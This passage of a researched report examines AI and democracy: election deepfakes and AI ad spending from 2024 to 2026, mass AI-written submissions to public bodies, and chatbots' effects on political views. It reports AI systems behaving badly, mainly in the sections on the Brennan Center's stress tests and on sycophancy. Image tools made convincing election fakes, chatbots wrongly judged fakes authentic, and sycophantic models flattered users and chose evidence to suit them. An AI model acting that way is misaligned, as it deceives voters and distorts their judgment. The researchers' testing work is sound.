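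Taiwan has gone further with paid advertisements. Fraudsters there used AI-made likenesses of well-known people to recommend fake investments. A 2024 law requires large online platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement and to take down fraudulent ones promptly after a warning. Platforms that don't can be liable for the victims' losses. Impersonation advertisements reportedly fell by 94%. That figure may overstate the fall in fraud, since fraudsters may have moved to private messages, where they are harder to count. A large fall is still plausible, because the law requires the companies that profit from the advertisements to do the checking. The law would be harder to apply to ordinary posts, such as the invented French coup, because making everyone prove their identity before posting would also expose the Venezuelan journalists who rely on AI presenters for protection.

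## AI-made content in elections from 2024 to 2026

Elections are the closest thing to a field test of AI-made content, because campaigns, pranksters and foreign governments all try to influence the same voters by the same date, fact-checkers pay closer attention than usual, and an official count follows. The elections of 2023 and 2024 were the first big round after ChatGPT's release, and many people expected AI to wreck them. Tech Policy Press reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of AI researchers in which 79% were seriously concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

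### The 2024 record

The case closest to the predictions was the fake Biden call that New Hampshire voters received just before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. The voice told them to save their vote for November instead of writing in Biden's name, although anyone who votes in a primary can also vote in the general election. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, describes the call as the first known large-scale use of a cloned voice to deter Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

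Tech Policy Press puts the number of voters called at up to 20,000, somewhat below the usual estimate of 25,000. Neither figure shows how many people stayed home because of the call. Some of those called had probably never planned to vote, and others may have voted because the news coverage annoyed them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. According to the summary in *Don't Panic Yet*, half of them were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. A propagandist can, for example, put a false caption on an old photograph or slow down a video until the speaker sounds drunk. PolitiFact found that many of the viral fakes in the American campaign were real footage edited without AI. The 78 cases include only those that journalists noticed, so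 they can't show how common deepfakes were.

Fact-checkers' records give a better idea of how common AI fakes were. AI featured in about 6% of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked, and in 1.9% of the material that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh. The fact-checker Logically Facts found it in 1.35% of its 1,695 checks, or about 23 cases. These figures count items rather than views, and fact-checkers may have missed the most convincing fakes. But AI fakes would have been as common as other falsehoods only if Logically Facts had missed more than 98% of them and caught all the others.

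### Slovakia and India

Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023 is the usual example of an election that a deepfake decided. Two days before the vote, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the leading pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. Robert Fico, the pro-Russian candidate, won.

The clip may have cost the pro-European party some votes, but the evidence that it decided the election is weak. The timing makes the claim plausible, because two days left little time for a correction. However, Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of the pro-European party. To account for that lead, the clip would have had to move about one voter in forty directly from the pro-European party to Fico's, or about one in twenty to some other party. The people most ready to believe the recording were also probably the least likely to vote for its target. *Don't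 Panic Yet* attributes both the clip's popularity and Fico's victory to social divisions, distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia.

Campaigns in India's 2024 election used AI heavily, and mostly openly. They made synthetic versions of candidates, celebrities and dead politicians, and translated messages in a country with more than 22 languages. A study of 2 million WhatsApp messages identified 1,858 that had gone viral, and fewer than two dozen of those contained AI-made content. AI therefore seems to have mattered more as a campaign tool than as a source of viral deception. The study can't rule out fakes that circulated in a few private groups without going viral.

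Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these cases meaningfully changed the results, but they did find that people had used AI to stir up hatred against politicians, a harm that vote totals don't measure.

### Five reasons to expect small effects

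Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who wrote *Don't Panic Yet* in July 2025, were already sceptical before the 2024 elections. They draw most of their reasons from older research on campaigns.

Campaigns rarely change many votes, whatever tools they use. A review of 40 field experiments in the United States found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections, and nine new experiments found the same. In a later study, researchers sent persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Similar ads made with AI would probably change few votes too. This is the strongest of the five reasons, but it applies best to general elections, where most voters already favour a party. Voters in a primary or a town election know less about the candidates and may be easier to sway.

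A message also has to reach people. AI makes ads cheaper to produce but doesn't lower the price of airtime. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few familiar news sources. Simon and Altay accept that a fake could have more influence when little other information is available on its subject.

Personal tailoring, the third point, has disappointed campaigns before. It requires accurate, recent data about each voter, and campaigns' files are often incomplete. Many people also dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. The large British experiments on chatbots, published at about the same time, also found that tailoring added little.

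Votes depend heavily on things a campaign message can't easily change. Many people form an attachment to a party early in life, and their income, religion and friends also affect how they vote. A fake video that appears in the last week of a campaign is one more influence alongside these.

Finally, people judge a claim partly by who makes it. A blurry phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a polished one from a stranger, and AI can improve the stranger's video without making the stranger more trusted. This reason is weaker when a fake comes through a source people already trust. The Iranian operators, for example, relied on the reputations of real news outlets when they placed articles by invented journalists in them.

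Simon and Altay also note that campaigns seldom used AI for persuasion in 2024, which limited the effect it could have had. This helps explain why AI had little apparent effect that year, but it gives no reason to expect the same in an election where campaigns use AI heavily.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began using AI-made content heavily in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. Its first count for 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), was $19.7 million. The total had quadrupled by the time the group published *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures below come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

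| Date of count in 2026 | Ads made or altered with AI | Spending on those ads | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The $187 million is separate from what the AI industry spent to support or defeat candidates.

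The Wesleyan researchers looked for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, followed reports by journalists and the tracking firm AdImpact, and confirmed other cases their own coders had flagged. They are sure they missed some. A synthetic crowd in the background is harder to spot than an obvious deepfake, such as an ad in Maine that showed a candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

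The spending figures measure what sponsors paid to show the ads, and an ad with one AI-made image counts in full. In May the total equalled about 1% of the nearly $2 billion campaigns had spent on advertising in congressional and governors' races. Some of the later growth reflects better counting, because the coders had only just started in May. The same change may explain part of the fall in disclaimers. The researchers at first relied more on disclaimers and news reports to find the ads, so ads with disclaimers were more likely to be counted. Still, 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April, which suggests that use really was growing fast.

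The difference between the parties is probably real too. Greenwood cites a survey of political consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day. But if Democrats used AI in less visible ways, the count would exaggerate the difference.

Many of the ads show opponents saying things they never said. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes one in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, strolls with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and tells him, "don't say affordable". Hochul never said it, and the ad had no disclaimer. Federal law doesn't require one, and only 30 states do. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made videos mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, PolitiFact reports, a lifelike Talarico declares that Jesus "was a radical feminist".

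Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports Republican strategists' view that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The election results are only weak evidence that the ads didn't sway voters. Republicans had a bad year for many reasons, and the ads might have helped them or backfired. In a poll of likely voters by the consultants' own foundation, 95% said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. No controlled study of the ads' effect on votes, turnout or trust appears to have come out in the month since the election.

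### What chatbots did with false election claims

Ordinary users can also make election fakes if AI companies let them. Researchers at the Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Ahmed, one of the researchers, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

The researchers took false claims about rigged machines, voting by noncitizens and similar subjects from the social media feeds of people who deny election results, and put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but some made smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. In a separate test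 using similar misleading prompts, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedging answers to 22% of the prompts and Google's Gemini to 18%.

Every image tool that the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools. A voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious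 picture may therefore be wrongly assured that it is real.

The contrast may exist because it is harder to write a rule for pictures. A sentence saying that noncitizens decided an election is false wherever it appears, but a picture of ballot stuffing could illustrate a training manual and misleads only when someone presents it as news. Still, most companies could do better than they have. By October, ChatGPT answered the researchers' prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic images. Gemini and Meta AI had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

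These tests show what someone could have made before the midterms, but not how many people made such images or how many voters saw them.

### Why "no decisive effect" is different from "no effect"

An effect is decisive if it changes who wins, which depends on the margin. If an AI-made attack ad moved 1% of voters from its target to the opponent, the target would lose an otherwise tied race by two points, but the outcome in a safe seat would not change.

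A typical experiment would probably miss a one-point effect. If researchers showed the ad to 1,000 voters and compared them with 1,000 who hadn't seen it, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points either way, so the study would most likely report no significant effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 39,000 people in each group.

*Don't Panic Yet* argues that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left visible traces, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. This is a good argument against very large effects. But polls are often wrong by a few points in ordinary elections, so a one-point shift would not stand out. Simon and Altay similarly conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

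The best way to measure a small effect would be to assign voters at random to three groups. One would see an AI-made ad, another would see an ad making the same accusation without AI, and the third would see neither. The comparison between the first two groups matters most, because an attack ad may work just as well with an actor or a cartoon. Earlier advertising experiments have included about 2 million voters, so the scale is feasible. But deceiving real voters before an election would be unethical, so researchers would have to label the ads clearly.

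A social media platform could avoid that problem by hiding AI-made political ads from a random group of users. Before the 2020 American election, researchers similarly removed all political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and found no effect on turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. This design misses effects that spread beyond the feed, since a user who never sees a deepfake may still hear about it from a friend or on the news.

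The effect of the New Hampshire calls would be easier to study. American voter records show who voted, though not for whom, so a researcher with the list of numbers could compare turnout among the people called with turnout among similar people who weren't. If the operative's choice of numbers was unrelated to people's interest in voting, lower turnout among those called would be good evidence that the calls worked.

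Trust is harder to study. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans increasingly distrust what elite institutions tell them, and that AI makes this worse. If fake ads make a whole country more cynical, people who saw none may lose as much trust as people who saw dozens, so comparing the two groups would miss the effect. Surveys over several years could detect the decline, but trust was falling before these ads existed. Researchers could test whether disclosure labels protect trust by comparing voters in states that adopt disclosure rules with voters in states that don't, before and after the rules take effect, but this wouldn't show how much of the wider decline AI had caused.

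## Mass AI-written submissions to public bodies

Between elections, people tell governments what they want by commenting on draft rules, appealing decisions, complaining and asking for records. Each of these used to take an evening or more, which kept the number of submissions close to what staff could read. The effort also showed officials how strongly people felt. *How AI Threatens Democracy* explains that legislators have good reason to respond most to people who feel strongly about an issue, and have long used letters to identify them.

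Suppose a town plans to close its library. A hundred residents depend on it, and 2,000 others would mildly prefer to keep it. If a letter takes an hour to write, 60 of the dependent residents and 20 of the others write to the council, so three-quarters of the letters come from people who depend on the library. If a chatbot can write the letter in a minute, 90 of the dependent residents and 1,000 of the others send one. Every letter is still honest, but only about 8% come from people who depend on the library. The council has a better idea of how many residents object, but it can no longer tell who would suffer most.

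### From copied comments to original letters

Fake comments were a problem before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported that New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign for repeal by broadband companies, and about 7.7 million from one college student who opposed it. The FCC repealed the rules. The fake comments probably didn't decide the matter, since there were millions on both sides, but they made the other 4 million or so comments harder to find.

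Many of the fake comments were recognizable because they repeated the same text. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner point out that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model can avoid this repetition by wording every comment differently.

Kreps and Kriner had already tested whether politicians would notice AI-written letters. In 2020 their students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers used these letters to generate more with GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* gives response rates of 17.3% for the human letters and 15.4% for the AI letters. The rates were almost identical on gun control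 and health, but the rate for AI letters was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so some offices probably noticed something odd. One AI letter, for example, came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today. A reply shows only that an office thought the letter worth answering, and the experiment didn't measure whether any letter influenced a vote.

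### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although such proposals usually attract a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy campaigns. The agency contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent the emails.

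Five replies are too few to show what share of the emails was fake, especially since people surprised by the question may have been more likely to answer. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. But two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails may have mattered.

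*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which demand on a service changed and officials or credible outsiders attributed the change to the public's use of AI. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In most cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers did not yet see agents using government websites on their own. The table shows five of the cases.

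| Service | Reported problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| German social courts | Some courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters ran to over 4,000 pages. | None described |
| Australian records requests | Officials cited a wave of AI-written requests. | The government considered bringing back fees. |
| Japanese energy plan consultation | Comments became longer and more numerous. | Officials blocked some internet addresses and dismissed comments in batches. |
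| Brazilian disability benefit | Applicants submitted fake medical certificates made with AI. | The agency improved its tools for detecting them. |
| South Korean online lawsuits | People with little legal knowledge filed more complicated claims. | Officials introduced a service for checking that case numbers are real. |

The collection can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. It probably also misses many cases, because it excludes any service whose problems nobody had publicly linked to AI. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, also says only that AI may explain why many public bodies received more records requests in 2025. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that requests to central government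 have reached record highs.

Most services have coped so far. A proposed US tax rule on digital assets drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Tax officials told GAO that they had enough staff and that the comments didn't substantially delay the rule. But they have no way to identify AI-written comments, and their software for finding duplicates will be less useful if AI words the same point differently for each person.

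Once people know that submission counts can be faked, they can dispute genuine ones too, as with the liar's dividend. In early 2026, opponents of a Washington State tax on high earners boasted that more than 60,000 people had signed in against it on the legislature's website. GeekWire reported that an advocacy group had alleged that fake sign-ins inflated the count. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) disputed the group's analysis. The available accounts don't establish that AI was involved.

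Mass AI-written submissions could spread next to ballot initiatives, in which citizens collect signatures to put a law to a public vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) argues that AI could draft the law, find likely supporters and tailor the campaign to each voter, doing in days what once took activists years. Its main example is an invented 2029 campaign against asylum seekers, so this remains a forecast. Signatures are harder to fake than comments where officials check them against the electoral roll, and a chatbot can't lawfully sign for voters, though it can help a campaign find 100,000 willing ones. The likelier problem is that voters would face more initiatives than they have time to study.

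### When the queue stops clearing

Suppose an office can read 500 submissions a day and receives 400, all from people with a genuine concern. If AI raises the total to 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 90,000 after 60 days. If staff read submissions in the order they arrive, one that arrives on day 60 will wait about six months.

The office might buy a filter to remove the 1,600 extra submissions it receives each day. If the filter wrongly rejected 5% of the 400 genuine ones, 20 people a day would go unheard, or 1,200 over the 60 days. For staff to keep up, it would also have to catch 1,480 of the 1,600 extra submissions, or 92.5%. A more lenient filter would reject fewer genuine submissions, but the backlog would start growing again.

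If all 2,000 submissions are honest, a filter for fakes can't help. The office could read 500 at random if it only wants to know what the public thinks. It would see all the common arguments, but it could easily miss the one engineer who spotted a flaw in the plan. Reading a sample doesn't work at all for benefit appeals, because each person needs an answer.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that each person can get more attention by submitting more, but when everyone does so, the channel slows down for all of them.

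### Who gains when writing is easy

The effort people put into writing to a public body has always reflected their education, free time and ability to afford a lawyer, as well as their concern. A worker who lost her disability claim might care more than anyone about the decision but not know how to write an appeal. A chatbot can explain the rules, draft the letter and remind her of the deadline. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill, notes that such tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

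The same analysis describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and writes objections to them within minutes. Its founders, a couple from Kent, are estimated to have spent hundreds of hours opposing one building conversion near their home. Objector saves other residents that work, but planning officers may receive far more objections, and people waiting for new homes may have to wait longer.

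Some governments have relied on people giving up on benefits they qualify for. Schmitz and colleagues report that Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps more eligible people apply, the department will spend more, but on payments they were already legally entitled to. Some extra claims will lack merit. In the German social courts, more people now challenge decisions that cost them money, but there is no evidence that AI has improved their chances of winning.

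mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) acknowledges both sides. The organisation was founded to make it easier to contact government, and it accepts that the sudden increase has burdened public bodies.

### What governments can do, and who loses

Fees are quick to introduce and have reduced demand before. But they deter poor people most, and many places forbid them for welfare applications. They may also fail to deter well-funded campaigns. At $5 an email, the campaign against the Californian air rules would have cost about $100,000 more, a small sum for an industry facing fees on millions of appliances. A fee per submission also doesn't discourage long submissions, such as a 4,000-page letter.

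Identity checks let an office limit how many submissions each person makes, and would stop a campaign from using residents' names without their knowledge. But they also exclude people without the right documents, may scare off a tenant who wants to report a landlord anonymously, and let the state keep a record of who complained. Planning Magazine quotes advisers who suggest lighter checks, such as asking for postcodes, but a campaign with a mailing list could easily supply them. Even strict checks would not have helped the town with the library, because all 1,090 letters came from real residents.

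Under a California act signed on 30 September, an AI system doesn't count as a "person" who can request records or comment on rules (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". The act also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. This ban is its most useful provision, because it targets forged letters without punishing people who get help with their writing. The volume limit is vaguer. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore their request. This could happen to a journalist who sends the same request to 400 cities.

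A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each federal agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. This would at least make agencies decide how to handle such comments before they arrive in large numbers.

AI triage, in which software sorts submissions before staff read them, is already common. Governments introduced AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. The agency staff Erickson (2026) interviewed hope AI will save time and reduce errors and bias, but they also have ethical and technical concerns. Triage is most likely to harm people who write in unusual ways, such as mixing English with another language, which caused many false alarms in the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used. Using AI to group letters that make the same argument is safer than using it to reject letters that look machine-written.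 Staff can then read a few letters from each group and every letter that fits no group, without having to decide who used a chatbot.

A government can also consult a panel of randomly selected citizens, which nobody can flood because the organisers invite the members. But a panel can easily miss the people a decision affects most. If a city of 500,000 picks 50 residents to discuss its night buses, and 200 nurses rely on one of the routes, the panel has about a 98% chance of including none of them. Panels are better suited to broad questions, such as how much to spend on buses, than to the details of one route, and they can't replace individual appeals.

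On some online platforms, participants vote on short statements instead of writing letters. Software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that appeal to several groups. Suppose 1,000 drivers and 100 cyclists take part. If 90% of drivers but only 10% of cyclists support removing a cycle lane, that proposal ranks below one for a safer junction that 70% of each group supports. Adding 5,000 fake drivers would not change this, but adding 200 fake cyclists who vote to remove the lane might. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore conclude that these platforms, like panels, still need a way to confirm that participants are real people. Voting on statements also disadvantages people whose problems take a page to explain, and small groups whose just demands are unpopular with everyone else.

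Redesigning a service takes longer but can leave fewer people worse off. A form with fixed questions is faster to process than a letter of any length. If a tax office already knows that a family qualifies for a payment, it can send the money without an application. Schmitz and colleagues recommend checking now which services are most exposed, because redesigns often need new laws and can take years. A government that waits until submissions surge will probably resort to fees and access limits, because it can introduce them quickly.

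## Chatbots and how people form political views

A resident who uses a chatbot to write to the council may also have learned about the issue from it. If millions of people rely on a few similar systems to understand politics, public reasoning could suffer even if most of the answers are good and nobody is deceiving anyone. People's arguments might become more alike, their existing opinions might harden, and they might get less practice at judging for themselves.

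### Who uses AI for news and voting

The Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in August 2026. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports the results on chatbots, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports those on search. The worldwide figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

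| Group and use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% | 15% |
| Americans who see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 65% | 77% |
| People worldwide who use chatbots for news every week | 7% | 10% |

AI summaries reach about five times as many Americans as chatbot news does, and people see them without asking for them. Some of the increase in reported exposure may only mean that people now notice the summaries more. Most people who get news from chatbots still use them as a supplement to other sources, since only 1% of Americans prefer to get news that way.

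Even fewer people use chatbots for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of American adults said in October that they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. In an April poll, *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), 63% of respondents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

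The small overall figures somewhat understate how much some people depend on chatbots. Worldwide, 17% of the youngest adults use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. About a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, which gives the chatbots some influence over what else they read.

### Homogenisation

A language model could attribute high rents to planning rules, investors, low wages or a lack of public housing, among other causes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that training on human ratings narrows this range of explanations, mostly in favour of uncontroversial ones. They are concerned about the effect on framing, meaning what people treat as the problem and which solutions they consider, and don't expect everyone to adopt one ideology. Older media research found that news coverage influenced how people framed issues more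 than it changed their minds.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) tested how a model's training affects the diversity of essays written with it. People wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. The parts people wrote themselves stayed just as varied, so the study gives no sign that the writers' own ideas became more alike.

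*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some received AI suggestions as they typed and others didn't. The suggestions made the Indian and American texts more similar, mostly by moving the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. The AI tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. The experiment was small and didn't concern politics, but a model that fails to suggest Diwali could also fail to suggest a political argument that is common in one region and rare in its training data.

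*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) provides early evidence that AI writing help can change opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others had one set up to argue that it is bad. Both the posts and the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. The experiment shows that people can absorb a slant from their tools, but it doesn't measure how much they absorb from ordinary chatbots, which aren't instructed to take sides.

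Losing variety can hurt a group even if AI helps every member of it. Suppose a housing plan has a hidden flaw, and each of ten councillors working alone has a 20% chance of spotting it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same model, which spots such flaws half the time. Each councillor is now much better at finding flaws, but the council's chance of finding this one has fallen to 50%. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI improved individual work but made different people's work more alike. It notes that researchers have hardly studied whether the same happens to decisions.

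The loss could also compound, because people's AI-influenced writing becomes training data for later models. Developers can protect a model from this by keeping older text in its training data, but that doesn't make people think independently again.

Some uniformity is useful, since people who share no facts or vocabulary can't argue productively. It also predates chatbots. For decades, most Americans who watched national television news chose among three networks. Developers have a reason to make models more original, because scientific research needs unusual ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that this incentive is weak in everyday conversations and government offices, where people often prefer a safe, consistent answer.

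### Measuring political slant

If people adopt a model's framing, it matters whether that framing favours one side. Researchers don't agree on what counts as neutral, so they define slant in different ways.

*More Human than Human* (Motoki et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's normal answers to a political questionnaire with the answers it gave when asked to respond as a Democrat or a Republican would. The normal answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat, and the paper defined this closeness as slant. The method is easy to repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to fill in questionnaires, and the result depends on how accurately the model imitates each party.

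Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models to describe political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability differed between models in ways that matched where their developers came from. This method is closer to ordinary use, although a harsh description of a politician may simply be accurate.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) define slant by what users perceive. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw the answers as leaning left. This definition is the most relevant one for a company that wants both sides to trust its product. But readers can perceive a slant in a true statement, and a model designed only to seem balanced might treat a well-established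 fact as a matter of opinion.

A chatbot's political slant can affect voters even if nobody intends it to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered voters discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, yet Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The effect would probably be much smaller outside an experiment, where few people discuss both candidates with a chatbot at length. Much of it might also fade before election day, as the effects faded in the experiments on deliberate persuasion.

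### How agreement hardens a view

A chatbot can make someone more confident without saying anything false. Suppose a voter thinks it 60% likely that a new policy would raise crime, and that ten accurate, equally strong pieces of evidence exist, five on each side. Each supporting piece multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each opposing piece divides them by the same amount. If she sees all ten, she stays at 60%. If a sycophantic chatbot shows her four supporting pieces and one opposing piece, her odds rise from 1.5 to about 5.1, or a probability of 84%. A neighbour who starts at 40% and gets the reverse selection ends up at 16%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 67.

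This happens only if they treat the selected evidence as unbiased. A voter who knows that the chatbot picks evidence to please her can give that evidence less weight. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse how such biased selection can make even a person who reasons well overconfident.

Sycophancy is common in chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it.

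Memory may make this worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear a loop in which the chatbot's answers influence what the user says next, and the chatbot then adapts. They also cite evidence from 2024 that models became less accurate when users showed they believed a false claim. Newer models seem firmer on at least one subject, since all six chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests refused to endorse false claims about rigged elections even under pressure.

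The evidence is weaker for politics than for personal quarrels. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, such as gun control. They conclude that sycophantic chatbots risk creating echo chambers. But the models that pushed people towards the extremes were instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect in the same research.

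Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best test of what ordinary sycophancy does to decisions. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding without AI. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without AI.

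This surprised experts, since 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that AI advice would make people's choices diverge. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot still gave people facts they lacked, and that people partly discounted its flattery. Choices converged more among regular AI users than among other people.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that any amount of sycophancy polarises people, but it doesn't settle whether sycophancy polarises them politically. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with party loyalty, and each conversation was short, with no memory of earlier months. Companies might also change how sycophantic their chatbots are. Participants liked the more sycophantic version less, which suggests that companies have little reason to increase sycophancy. But Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot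 that agreed with them to one that challenged them. Both findings can be true if users enjoy mild agreement but find constant praise useless.

### Similar wording over different beliefs

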